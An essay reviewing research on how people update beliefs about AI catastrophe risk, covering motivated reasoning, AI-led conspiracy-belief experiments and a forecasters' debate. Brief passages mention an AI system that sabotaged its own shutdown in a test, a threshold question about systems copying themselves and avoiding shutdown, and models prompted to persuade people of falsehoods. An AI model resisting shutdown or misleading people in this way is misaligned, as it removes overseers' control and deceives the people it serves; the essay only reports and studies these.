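If a sceptic's view does not rest on the objection she states, refuting that objection should barely change her credence, although it may rightly change a listener's a great deal. Suppose both give an 80 per cent chance that people could always switch a dangerous system off. The sceptic puts the chance of catastrophe at 2 per cent if that is true and 3 per cent if it is false, because her view rests on an expectation that progress will stall. A conclusive refutation therefore raises her credence only from 2.2 to 3 per cent. The listener has no view about progress. He also puts the chance of catastrophe at 2 per cent if people could always switch the system off, but at 15 per cent if they could not, so the same refutation raises his credence from 4.6 to 15 per cent.

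The sceptic's calm therefore does not show that the refutation failed or that she is stubborn. The believer can find out why she is calm by asking what she would expect if the off switch did not work. Her answer would show him that he still has to address whether progress will stall.

The sceptic is right to stay near 3 per cent only if her other reason is good. A cause of a belief need not be evidence for it. If her estimate is really low because the idea reminds her of a film, the refutation leaves that cause in place, but she has less support for her estimate than she thought. She should then ask how often ideas that sounded like films have come true, and whether the resemblance justifies so low a number.

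She may also find that her credences conflict. Suppose she said she would go to 15 per cent if somebody proved her wrong about the off switch. A believer then proves her wrong, and she accepts the proof but notices that she feels as safe as before. Unless she has learned something else in the meantime, she should either raise her credence to 15 per cent or admit that the earlier figure was wrong and look for the reason she left out. A believer who said her fear depended on one argument, and who is just as afraid after that argument fails, has the same choice.

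## Motivated reasoning among sceptics and believers

In *motivated reasoning*, the conclusion a person wants to reach affects how she reasons. Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, reviewed experiments and concluded that people tend to believe what they want to believe, but only "to the extent that reason permits". Someone who wants a conclusion tries to build a case for it that would persuade a neutral observer. She searches her memory for facts and rules of evidence that support it, and feels objective because she does not notice that the search is one-sided. If she cannot build a plausible case, she gives up the conclusion.

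In one of Kunda's experiments, men and women read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who consumed little. The men showed no such difference, and neither did the women when the article described the risks as mild. If heavy consumers had doubted the article only because they knew more about caffeine, the men should have shown the same pattern.

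On this account, a sceptic who wants AI to be safe will respond to a refutation by looking for another respectable reason, and her credence won't change as long as she can find one. Kunda considered it possible but unproven that motivated people ask themselves "one directional question after another", such as whether a study's method was faulty, its author incompetent or its results weak. *Morally offensive scientific findings* reports a related pattern, in which people offended by a finding endorsed contradictory complaints, for example that the samples were too small and that anecdotes are more informative than data, or that the researchers were both unintelligent and crafty.

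A believer should ask a sceptic for all her reasons, and how much each one matters, before answering any of them, because an honest sceptic with several reasons will also mention another when one fails. If she then thinks of a new reason after every refutation, and it always brings her credence back to exactly where it was, she is probably choosing reasons to fit that credence. A believer who stays at 90 per cent while one route to catastrophe after another turns out to be blocked deserves the same suspicion.

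Kunda's account also gives the believer some reason to keep refuting objections. The sceptic will eventually run out of plausible reasons for her view, and if she cares about seeming reasonable to herself, she should then change her mind.

### Attitude roots

In 2017 the psychologists Matthew Hornsey and Kelly Fielding proposed a model of why people reject scientific findings. As Martin, a retired accounting professor, summarises it, creationism and opposition to vaccines are *surface attitudes*, sustained by underlying motives called *attitude roots*. The six kinds of root are ideologies, a tendency to believe in conspiracies, vested interests, the wish to express one's identity, the need to belong to a group, and fears or phobias. For example, a man terrified of needles might say that a vaccine has not had enough testing, but showing him the trial results would not make him less afraid.

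Hornsey and Fielding therefore recommend working with the motive instead of against it, for instance by telling such a man that vaccination could spare him injections later. Someone who dismisses AI risk because she dislikes regulation might listen more readily if a believer told her that accepting the risk would not commit her to any particular law. That reassurance may get her to consider the evidence, but it is not evidence that a catastrophe is likely.

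It is hard to tell which root an objection comes from. *Psychological profiles of anti-vaccination argument endorsement* notes that the idea of a secret plot to control the population could appeal to someone who believes in conspiracies or to someone who resents losing freedom, and that people may not know their own motives. According to *Difficulties faced by physicians from four European countries in rebutting antivaccination arguments*, a review of more than 2,000 arguments against vaccination found 11 roots. With that many, an analyst could probably find one for almost any argument, including a good one.

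The model was built for cases in which scientists largely agree. Vaccines work, for example, so it makes sense to ask why some people deny it. AI researchers disagree about catastrophe, so nobody can assume that sceptics are making a mistake that needs a psychological explanation. Hornsey and Fielding say that everyone has attitude roots, including scientists, so believers in AI risk have them too.

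### An experiment on the death penalty

The best-known evidence of motivated reasoning comes from an experiment that Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper published in 1979. Guess and Coppock (2020) describe its design. The researchers chose 48 Stanford students with firm views on the death penalty, half for it and half against, and showed each of them two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deterred murder and the other that it did not. They also varied which study used which method, so that neither side's evidence was better overall.

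In one experiment, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read two studies, one that found it deterred crime and one that found it did not, along with criticisms and replies. Supporters rated the study that found deterrence as better conducted by 3.1 points on a scale from −8 to 8, while opponents preferred the other study by 1.8 points. Afterwards, supporters said they had become more favourable to the death penalty and opponents said they had become more hostile to it. If people usually respond to mixed evidence this way, a long debate about AI could push believers and sceptics further apart.

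Guess and Coppock repeated the procedure with 118 people online and got very similar results. They also randomly assigned other participants to receive different amounts of evidence for or against deterrence, which the original researchers had not done. When they compared these groups, both supporters and opponents had moved towards the side the evidence favoured. They also note that the original experiment asked students how much their views had changed. Later researchers who instead compared people's views before and after did not find the two sides moving apart on average. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, found that some people become more extreme after reading mixed evidence, but not many.

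People can therefore criticise a study and still learn from it. A sceptic who calls a reply feeble may still have moved slightly towards the believer's view. A believer who wants to know the reply's effect should ask how likely she now thinks catastrophe is, rather than what she thinks of the reply.

### Different starting points and different sources

Two people who care only about the truth can also disagree about how good a study is. Suppose a study reports that a common training method makes AI systems resist being switched off. Before reading it, a worried reader thought this 80 per cent likely and a doubtful reader 20 per cent. Both assume that half of such studies are good and reach the right answer 90 per cent of the time, and that the rest are no better than a coin toss.

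By Bayes' rule, the worried reader should now think it 60 per cent likely that the study is good, and the doubtful reader only 34 per cent. Their ratings differ because each reasons that a good study would probably have found the truth, and they disagree about what the truth is. But both should become more confident in the study's conclusion, the worried reader rising to 90 per cent and the doubtful reader to 37 per cent. Guess and Coppock's participants similarly rated the evidence differently but moved in the same direction.

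Kunda accepted that prior beliefs might explain the result from 1979. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, argue that the same problem affects two standard kinds of experiment. In one, researchers describe the same method as leading to either a welcome or an unwelcome conclusion. In the other, they attribute the same information to a political party that the participant either likes or dislikes. Both changes affect more than what people want to believe. An unwelcome conclusion is often also surprising, and people tend to trust a party less if they dislike it.

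Druckman and McGrath (2018), in *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning In Climate Change Preference Formation*, make a similar case about climate change. Someone who distrusts climate scientists may reject their report as firmly as someone who wants it to be wrong, and most studies cannot distinguish the two. This matters for persuasion because the distrustful person might accept the same evidence from a source she trusts. Druckman and McGrath add that an honest listener can even move away from a message if she thinks the speaker is well informed but has interests opposed to hers. For example, an AI executive's warning about extinction might leave her less worried if she suspects it is meant to bring about rules that would keep out competitors.

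Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, tried to avoid this problem by changing only the order in which people received information, which should not affect a rational person's final beliefs. In their first experiment, American participants learned which party tended to support a ballot proposal either before or after reading other information about it. The order had no detectable effect, so party loyalty did not seem to distort how participants read the other information.

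The second experiment left out the parties and randomly assigned people to argue for or against a proposal. When people learned their side only after reading the information, those who had to argue in favour were about 7 per cent likelier to report that they would back the proposal in a vote than those who had to oppose it. When people knew their side from the start, the difference was nearly 12 per cent. Little and Nunnari suggest that motivated reasoning may be most common among people who spend their time arguing, such as activists and politicians. That description also fits people who write lists of objections to AI risk and those who write the replies. A newcomer can protect herself a little by reading both cases before telling anyone which side she is on.

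### Trusting other people to have the answer

A sceptic who loses an argument may also reasonably keep her view, because she holds only part of the evidence for it. Sommer (2026), in *In the Mind or in the World?*, argues that differences in where the evidence is can explain why some beliefs seem to behave differently from others. The evidence for a political belief, for instance, is spread so widely that nobody has much of it. Levy, in *Belief and the failure to act or infer*, explains that it can be rational for someone not to change her mind if she trusts certain experts more than the person arguing with her and thinks those experts may have a rebuttal she does not know.

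Suppose a sceptic expects AI progress to stall because a researcher she trusts expects it to. A believer gives her a reply that she thinks is 90 per cent likely to be right. She thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the researcher would have changed his mind by now if the reply were right, and a 5 per cent chance if it were wrong. Since he has not changed his mind, she should lower her estimate to about 65 per cent. But if he has never heard the reply, his opinion is no evidence about whether it is right, and she should stay at 90 per cent.

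Levy thinks lack of expertise explains more than scattered evidence does. The Monty Hall problem fits into a paragraph, so anyone who reads it has all the evidence. Yet when the columnist Marilyn vos Savant published the right answer, more than 10,000 people wrote to deride her, some of them with doctorates in mathematics. They would have done better to defer to her. In Levy's view, people who cannot judge a question for themselves should usually keep trusting the experts they rely on, unless they find strong evidence that those experts are unreliable or that the expert consensus is not what they thought.

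That advice is harder to follow when experts disagree, as they do about AI. Both sceptics and believers have to choose whom to trust, and Levy observes that people tend to defer to those who seem to share their values. Perhaps nobody has the rebuttal. The sceptic may assume that engineers have one, while the engineers assume that a safety researcher does. She can check by asking the researcher she trusts how he would answer the believer, and she should become less confident if he has no answer. A believer who is sure that some well-known writer must have dealt with an objection should check in the same way.

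### Motives in the debate about AI

Both sceptics and believers may have motives for holding their views. Developers have salaries, shares and reputations that depend on AI, and few people want to think that their life's work could kill everyone. People outside the industry may dismiss the danger because they don't want to fear for themselves or their children. Believers may have friends who share their worry, jobs funded by worried donors, and pride in having seen the danger early. Someone who gave up another career to work on AI risk would find it painful to conclude that the risk was tiny.

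The same motive can often explain opposite claims. An executive with shares in an AI company could play the danger down to avoid regulation, or play it up to make the product seem powerful. If the shares would explain either claim equally well, they do not explain why the executive made one rather than the other. People also see motives more easily in their opponents. One commenter on the LessWrong post *5 psychological reasons for dismissing x-risks from AGI* went through its categories and attributed them to motivated reasoning among those who dismiss the risk.

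Few studies from 2025 or 2026 measure any of these motives directly. *Motivated reasoning about artificial intelligence in public policy* reports two experiments in Germany, neither about catastrophe, in which people's attitudes to AI substantially biased their reasoning about it in three policy areas. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) proposes that people avoid messages about extinction partly because they avoid thinking about death. In its test of messages on 1,063 people, extinction was the least effective theme, and jobs and children were the most. This avoidance could explain the result, but so could a belief that AI is more likely to take people's jobs than to cause human extinction.

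Professional interests raise the same difficulty. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that 42 per cent agreed that human-level AI was too far away to be worth worrying about. Safety researchers differed from academics and engineers in their answers. The respondents' jobs may have shaped their beliefs, or they may have chosen their jobs because of what they already believed.

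Party loyalty is probably not a major motive so far. When Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, they started from the observation that AI had not become a strongly polarising political issue. People may still be loyal to smaller groups, such as the communities formed around AI safety or around building AI faster.

Researchers could adapt the caffeine experiment to measure financial motives. They could recruit engineers with similar knowledge, only some of whom own shares in an AI company, and show them all evidence that AI is dangerous. If the shareholders were less convinced than the others by this evidence, but just as convinced by equally surprising evidence that did not threaten the company, money would be a likely explanation. The same design would work for safety researchers, using evidence that the risk is smaller than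 they thought.

In the meantime, people can test themselves. Kunda describes a later study by Lord, Lepper and Preston in which people judged the death penalty studies more evenly when asked how they would have judged the same study if it had found the opposite. Telling them to be objective did not have this effect. A believer impressed by a test in which an AI system sabotaged its own shutdown could ask what faults she would have found in the test if the system had shut down as instructed.

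### How much a motive should count

A person's claim is weaker evidence when they have a motive to make it. Suppose a listener thinks a new safeguard is as likely to work as not, and an engineer then says that it works. An engineer with nothing at stake would say so 90 per cent of the time if it worked and 20 per cent of the time if it did not, so the listener's credence should rise to 82 per cent. An engineer whose shares depend on the safeguard might say so 95 per cent of the time if it worked and 80 per cent of the time if it did not, so the listener's credence should rise only to 54 per cent.

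If the engineer with shares says instead that the safeguard does not work, the listener's credence that it works should fall to 20 per cent, because she would rarely say this if it were false. For the same reason, a safety researcher who depends on worried donors gives weaker evidence when she says a danger is large than when she says it is smaller than she thought.

Learning about the shares should only move the listener back towards the even odds he started with, because the shares are not evidence that the safeguard fails. Similarly, someone who learns that every prominent sceptic has money in AI should give the sceptics' reassurances less weight, but has no reason to be more worried than if the sceptics had said nothing.

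Motives matter much less when a listener can check the argument. If the engineer explains how to test the safeguard, and the listener runs the test and finds that the safeguard works, her shares are irrelevant. They matter again if he has to trust her for part of the argument, such as her assurance that she left out no failed tests. A listener who cannot follow the argument at all is relying on her word, and should give it less weight because of her shares.

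A believer who learns that a sceptic owns shares in an AI company may ignore her assurance that the off switch will work, but he still has to answer any reason she gives for thinking so. She also has to answer his arguments, even if donors worried about AI catastrophe pay his salary.

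## What experiments show when people's stated reasons are refuted

If people's beliefs depend partly on the reasons they state, refuting those reasons should weaken the beliefs. The laboratory studies of confabulation cannot settle whether this happens with beliefs people have held for years. To find out, researchers have to measure such beliefs before and after refuting the reasons people give for them.

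The most informative experiments of this kind are about conspiracy theories. They are useful because participants describe a belief and their evidence for it in their own words, then receive a reply to that evidence. Citing these studies does not imply that AI sceptics resemble people who think the moon landing was faked. Nearly all the theories in the studies are false, whereas informed people disagree about AI catastrophe, and the same method could equally test the reasons people give for expecting catastrophe.

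### Talking to an AI about a conspiracy theory

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, studied 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Each participant described the theory and their evidence for it. The language model GPT-4 Turbo condensed the description into one sentence, which the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The treatment group then had three rounds of conversation with the model, which was given their reasons and instructed to change their minds. The control group talked to it about an unrelated topic, such as whether cats are better than dogs.

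In two experiments, an AI argued against a conspiracy theory that each participant in the treatment group believed. Their belief fell by 16.8 and 12.3 points more than in the control group, and in the first experiment the effect was still present two months later. Belief fell less, by about 6 points, among people who considered the theory extremely important to their view of the world. Belief in conspiracy theories that the conversation had not covered also fell slightly. Belief did not fall significantly among participants who had named a conspiracy that really happened, such as the CIA's MK Ultra programme. These were only 1.2 per cent of cases, so this is weak evidence that the AI changed people's minds only when they were wrong.

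These results left open whether refuting people's reasons had caused the change. It may also have come from the AI being polite, fluent and patient, or from some participants trusting it as a neutral party. The measurement had a problem too, because the sentence people rated often included their own evidence. For example, someone who learns that a rod held the flag out could give a much lower rating to "the moon landing must be fake because the flag waved" and still be sure that the landing was fake.

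### Removing one ingredient at a time

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, addressed both problems in two further experiments with 2,193 people in total. The first had 1,290 participants, whose belief in their theory initially averaged 82 points. The researchers changed one feature of the procedure for each group.

| Change to the standard procedure | Average fall in belief |
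|---|---|
| None | 10.9 |
| The AI aimed to inform people, not to persuade them | 11.6 |
| The AI kept its replies short | 13.8 |
| The researchers presented the conversation as a debate | 11.9 |
| The researchers warned people that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| People rated their belief before giving their evidence | 10.3 |
| The sentence people rated left out their own evidence | 13.3 |
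| The AI avoided facts and reasoned argument | 3.8 |

Only the last change made a clear difference. The AI still told people that their theory was false, but it relied on stories, analogies and appeals to feeling, such as asking people with theories about 9/11 to think of the victims. It made fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions. Belief fell only about a third as much as in the standard conversation.

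The 13.3-point fall deals with the problem of the flag. If people had only conceded that their evidence was bad, their ratings should have fallen less when the sentence left that evidence out. They fell at least as much, so the conversations weakened belief in the theory itself. (The difference between 13.3 and 10.9 could easily be due to chance.)

It is less clear that refuting people's reasons changed their minds, because the AI also gave them new evidence against the theories. In Pollock's terms, its claim that the Apollo flag had a rod along its top edge undercuts a reason for thinking the landing was faked, while its claim that a fake landing would have required thousands of people to keep a secret for over 50 years rebuts the theory itself. The experiment did not separate the two kinds of claim, so the new evidence may account for much of the change in belief. A believer in AI catastrophe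 also makes both kinds of claim when they answer a sceptic's point about off switches and then describe an AI system that sabotaged its own shutdown.

The experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least 6 or 7 points, more than half of the standard effect. Politeness or length may therefore contribute a smaller amount without being detected.

The second experiment had 903 participants and used a newer model, GPT-5.2. Belief fell by 14.6 points after the standard conversation, by 11.8 points after a single message, and by 1.4 points in a control group that discussed an unrelated topic. The single-message result is encouraging for anyone who writes answers to objections, but the AI wrote each message for one person's stated reasons, which someone writing a list for many readers cannot do.

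Most participants still believed their theory afterwards. Of those who started above the midpoint of the belief scale, 16.5 per cent ended below it after the standard conversation in the first experiment, and 23.1 per cent in the second. Average belief in the second experiment fell from 80.5 to 65.9, which is still closer to "probably true" than to "uncertain".

An average fall in belief does not show whether the people who hardly changed their minds found the replies unconvincing, had other reasons, or had never relied on the reasons they stated. In a stricter test, people would also rate their own evidence before and after the conversation. If someone gave up the evidence but kept the belief, one could fairly conclude that the belief rested on something else.

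When the researchers asked participants after the first experiment what had or had not persuaded them, those whose belief had fallen mostly mentioned facts and logic. This is weak evidence, because they may have been guessing. The comparison with the version that avoided facts is much stronger evidence, because the researchers assigned people to it at random. In the second experiment, people who had often heard arguments against their theory changed their minds about as much as those who had not. Someone who has heard many replies to her doubts about AI may therefore still change her mind when she hears a good one.

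### Reasons that people have only just learned

The link between reasons and belief is clearer when researchers supply the reasons. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello and colleagues recruited people who were unsure about a conspiracy theory and had an AI argue for it. With an ordinary version of GPT-4o, belief rose by 11.9 points. The researchers then told participants that the AI had misled them, and a second conversation refuted its false claims. Belief fell by 15.4 points, to slightly below where it had started.

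So refuting the new reasons removed all of the belief they had produced. Learning that the AI had lied probably contributed, because it would make people distrust everything the AI had said. The participants also had only a few minutes to find other support for their new belief. A sceptic who began to doubt AI risk after reading an article last week may be as easy to persuade as they were, but one who has doubted it for years will probably have other reasons.

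### When there are few facts to cite

A believer who answers a sceptic about AI often has no decisive fact to offer, because nobody has observed a superhuman system. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) studied a similar situation in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*. They ran one experiment within days of the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 and another within days of the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Conspiracy theories were already spreading, and little evidence was available, especially about the man who shot at Trump.

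Conversations with an AI still reduced people's belief in their theories by about 7 points more than conversations on an unrelated topic. They also reduced belief more than a list of the known facts did, with a difference of 5.6 points in the first experiment and 6.5 in the second. In the Trump experiment, the AI used less evidence than it had against older theories. It more often advised people to wait for information, asked what would support or challenge their suspicions, and pointed out that an unanswered question is not evidence of a plot.

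But these conversations did not detectably raise trust in the official explanation of the attempt on Trump, perhaps because no clear one existed yet. One would expect this result from undercutting replies. Similarly, showing that nobody has good evidence for an objection to AI risk may make a sceptic less sure of the objection without making her much more worried.

The effects do not always last as well as they did in 2024. *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025) reports that AI conversations about popular myths in education, such as the idea that each pupil has a learning style, worked better than a textbook passage at first and after ten days, but the difference was gone after two months. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that 36 to 42 per cent of the effect of a political conversation remained after a month. A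 survey taken straight after a debate about AI may therefore overstate the debate's lasting effect.

### Answering common objections

Altay, Schwartz and colleagues, in *Scaling up interactive argumentation by providing counterarguments with a chatbot*, tested something closer to the lists of answers to objections that believers in AI risk publish. They gave some people a short argument that scientists agree on the safety of genetically modified organisms, and gave others good answers to the most common objections. Compared with a control message, the short argument made attitudes more positive, and the answers made them much more positive. The answers had this effect whether people saw them all at once or used a chatbot to choose the ones that interested them. Attitudes changed most among the people who had been most hostile.

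A list of answers can therefore change minds without a conversation. But the answers also contained reassuring information that would be new to someone who had never raised the objection, so the experiment does not show that people's attitudes had depended on their own objections. Altay and colleagues could also cite scientific agreement, whereas believers in AI risk cannot truthfully say that scientists agree with them about catastrophe.

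Public replies can also influence people other than the objector. In six experiments with 1,773 participants, Philipp Schmid and Cornelia Betsch (2019) studied audiences who heard someone deny scientific findings, for example about vaccination. The denier's message made people less favourable to vaccination. Replying reduced this effect compared with leaving the denier unanswered, whether the reply gave the facts or exposed a rhetorical technique, such as demanding that a vaccine be perfectly safe. Using both methods together worked no better than using one.

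So a believer who answers a famous sceptic may persuade many readers even if the sceptic never changes his mind. Exposing the sceptic's rhetorical technique can persuade them, but it doesn't show that his conclusion is false. Someone who demands an impossible degree of proof of AI risk is arguing badly, but may still be right that the risk is small.

Some researchers used to fear that corrections would *backfire*, making people believe the false claim more strongly. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested corrections on 52 divisive political issues, where this seemed most likely, with more than 10,000 participants, and found none that backfired. Believers in AI catastrophe therefore have little reason to fear that a careful answer will make a typical sceptic more sceptical. Costello and colleagues note in their review of earlier work that corrections of conspiracy theories and related misinformation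 tend to have modest effects, so the usual risk is that the answer will do very little.

### Moral decisions that reasons rarely reverse

Stanley, Dougherty and colleagues (2018), in *Reasons probably won't change your mind*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They asked people to choose between two options in a moral dilemma, then to consider reasons for their choice, reasons for the other option, or both. People who saw only opposing reasons were slightly more likely to switch than people who saw only supporting ones. Most kept their first choice whatever they read, and they rated the reasons that supported it more highly. Rehren (2020), who gave people no arguments, similarly found that reasons did not easily explain changes in their moral judgements over time.

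These results conflict less with the conspiracy experiments than they seem to. Stanley and colleagues counted how many people switched from one option to the other. By that measure, the conspiracy conversations also failed with most people, since fewer than a quarter of those who began above the midpoint ended below it. If someone's confidence in a moral choice fell from 80 to 66 per cent, they would still choose the same option, so a record of choices alone would not show this drop.

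The two kinds of experiment also gave people different things to read. A reason for the other option in a dilemma need not refute a person's reason for their own choice. Someone may agree that lying would spare a friend's feelings and still think it wrong because the friend deserves the truth. Moral dilemmas also depend heavily on values, while many objections to AI risk, such as the one about off switches, are claims about how machines or people will behave. Evidence would probably have more effect on those claims. Objections about which risks deserve attention may be more like the dilemmas.

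### A trial that is still missing

None of these experiments compares refuting a person's own objection with refuting someone else's, which would be the most direct test of whether stated reasons matter. Researchers could ask sceptics to estimate the probability of AI catastrophe and give their main objection, then pair up people with different objections. For example, Anna might say that people could switch a dangerous system off, and Ben that progress will stall. In a randomly chosen half of the pairs, each person would read a reply to their own objection. In the other half, each would read the reply to their partner's.

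Each reply would be equally likely to go to either person, so the quality of the replies could not explain a difference between the two groups. If people changed their views much more after reading a reply to their own objection, their stated reasons were probably helping to support their view. If both groups changed their views equally, they were probably responding to new information in general, or to reading a confident expert. The same trial should include people who expect a catastrophe and read refutations of their reasons.

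The closest evidence comes from the political trials by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which 76,977 people in Britain talked to AI models. In some conversations the model had information about the person, which could include their initial opinion and their written reasons for it. This personalisation increased persuasion by only 0.43 points on average, and by less than 1 point in every version tested. A typical conversation moved people by about 9 points, so knowing their stated reasons seems to have added little.

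That result does not replace the missing trial. People who talked to a model without this information could still raise their objections during the conversation, which averaged seven turns, and the model could answer them. The difference between the two groups may therefore have been much smaller than the difference between answering someone's objection and ignoring it. The result is also an average that includes methods using details such as age and party, which have little to do with people's reasons.

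The trial would need to be large. With about 350 people in each group, the second experiment in *Just the Facts* could reliably detect a difference of 4.6 points. Detecting a difference of 2 points with similar measurements would take about 1,850 people per group.

### Persuading people of falsehoods

Even a perfect trial of this kind would show only what changes people's minds. In several recent experiments, AI models made to argue for false answers were often persuasive.

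In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people for correct answers in a quiz with two options per question. People working alone got 70.2 per cent right. Accuracy rose to 82.4 per cent when Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for the right answer and fell to 55.1 per cent, a slightly larger change, when it argued for the wrong one.

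The truth still had some advantage, because people would have got fewer answers wrong than right without the model. The model corrected about 41 per cent of the answers they would have got wrong, and led them to get wrong about 22 per cent of those they would have got right. Suppose an observer thinks an argument is as likely to be right as wrong, and then sees it change a quiz-taker's mind. On these figures, the observer should become about 66 per cent confident that the argument is right.

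True arguments may lose their advantage over false ones when people know less about the subject. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) used puzzles about physics, logic and probability on which students did no better than guessing. In the first experiment, an AI persuaded people 82 per cent of the time when it argued for a false answer and 76 per cent of the time when it argued for a true one, a difference that could be due to chance. If arguments for false answers succeed as often as arguments for true ones, an argument's success is no evidence that its answer is true.

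Feedback helped people decide whom to trust. When the researchers revealed the correct answer after each conversation, people came to follow an AI's advice 67 per cent of the time if it had always been right, and 21 per cent of the time if it had always been wrong. Without feedback, they followed the AI that was always right 38 per cent of the time and the one that was always wrong 48 per cent of the time, so they did not learn to avoid the bad adviser. Nobody can give such feedback on predictions of AI catastrophe.

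The amount of information is part of what persuades people. In the trials by Hackenburg and colleagues, each additional factual claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. When the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to focus on facts and evidence, it made more than 25 claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10, and the share of accurate claims fell from 78 to 62 per cent. The false claims do not seem to have made it persuasive, since telling another model to invent information did not make that model more persuasive. People apparently responded to how much evidence there seemed to be. In *Just the Facts*, by contrast, halving the length of the replies did not detectably reduce persuasion, but even the short conversations contained about 18 claims.

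Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI models with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The models moved people's opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and prepared for about eight hours. The models' replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited a model to the debaters' speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Someone who loses an argument about AI catastrophe, whether sceptic or believer, may only have had fewer facts ready.

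An argument can mislead people even when every fact in it is true. Costello and colleagues also told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments when promoting conspiracy theories. With this instruction, the model sometimes refused to promote them, and belief rose by 4.6 points on average, compared with 11.9 without the instruction. But belief still rose by about 5 points in the quarter of those conversations with the most accurate claims, because the model could choose suggestive facts and leave out their context. A sceptic who has just changed her mind about AI risk, or a believer who has just stopped worrying, therefore has reason to look for what the other side would have added.

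## What has moved people's estimates of AI risk

Researchers have also tried to change people's minds about AI risk itself. In the most thorough attempt, in April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 sceptics and 11 people worried about AI. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, who have outstanding records of predicting world events, and the other two were experts. The worried participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew a lot about AI. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) gives the full results, and *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (*Risk Analysis*, 2025) also covers the project.

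The Institute had tried something similar in its 2022 tournament. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 at 0.38 per cent and the median AI expert put it at 3 per cent, and neither group persuaded the other much. Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had hardly encountered the arguments for AI risk and could not absorb them while debating a dozen other questions. The 2023 project dealt only with AI and allowed far more time. Sceptics read a series of essays by the philanthropist Holden Karnofsky and questioned specialists in AI risk. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, in which they had to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31.

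| Chance of AI catastrophe by 2100 | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Worried participants | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

Catastrophe here meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, so AI ruling over billions of surviving people would not count. This definition explains only part of the gap, because the medians were still 1 and 32 per cent when the organisers asked about AI killing more than 60 per cent of humanity within five years.

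In percentage points, nearly all the narrowing came from the worried side, where six of the 11 lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. Three of the six said they did so because politicians and the public were taking AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4 that spring, a reason based on news rather than a sceptic's argument. Of the other three, one had learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared, one now thought it more likely that AI would take over without a catastrophe of this kind, and one gave no reason. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates and four lowered them, not counting one who corrected a typing error. Their median estimate rose slightly, but their mean fell.

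In odds, the median sceptic began at about 1 to 1,000 and the median worried participant at 1 to 3, which is 333 times as high. By the end, the worried participant's odds were about 208 times the sceptic's. Moving a sceptic from 0.10 to 25 per cent would take more than 14 independent refutations, each as strong as the one in the first off switch example, which multiplied the odds by 1.5. After five such refutations, the sceptic would still be below 1 per cent.

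These sceptics heard the whole case, unlike the many people who drop out of an argument early. But the organisers had chosen people whose estimates were still below 1 per cent after the 2022 tournament, which excluded anyone the earlier arguments had persuaded. The project therefore shows little about how newcomers would respond. It was also small and had no comparison group that made the same forecasts without the debate.

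Opponents who work together on other subjects also tend to keep their views. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 per cent of scholars who had taken part in such projects reported a change of belief, 24 per cent reported none, and 41 per cent gave a complicated answer. These scholars often had results from a joint experiment, whereas the forecasters had no experiment that could show by the end of May what would happen by 2100.

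### What the two sides still disagreed about

Rosenberg and colleagues found moderate evidence against the idea that the groups had misunderstood each other or not tried hard enough, since both could summarise the other side's arguments well. They also asked participants for *cruxes*, here meaning questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their estimates as much as possible. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas.

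One of the best questions was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find a system that could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For the median pair of one sceptic and one worried participant, learning the answer should reduce the gap between their estimates by roughly 5 per cent, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

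It would be surprising if a single question moved estimates much more. By conservation of expected evidence, a sceptic at 0.12 per cent can give at most a 0.6 per cent chance to her estimate ever reaching 20 per cent, because 0.6 per cent of 20 is 0.12. If she expected to see alarming evidence soon, her estimate would already be higher. It could still jump if something unlikely happened.

Sceptics and worried participants also differed in what evidence they were waiting for. Sceptics generally found theoretical arguments unpersuasive but said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would change their estimates. Their best cruxes concerned lethal technologies and AI systems that harmfully seek power, while those of the worried group mostly concerned progress in alignment. Two popular topics of debate, AI's economic effects in the next few years and its progress in many specific skills,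 were weak cruxes. A believer who answers the doubts that would matter most to himself may therefore fail to address those on which the sceptic's view depends.

For both groups, one of the most informative questions was whether their own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants would more likely take a change of mind among people they trust as a sign of important new evidence than simply follow the crowd. If so, a reply that convinces one respected sceptic could have more effect than the same reply sent separately to a hundred sceptics.

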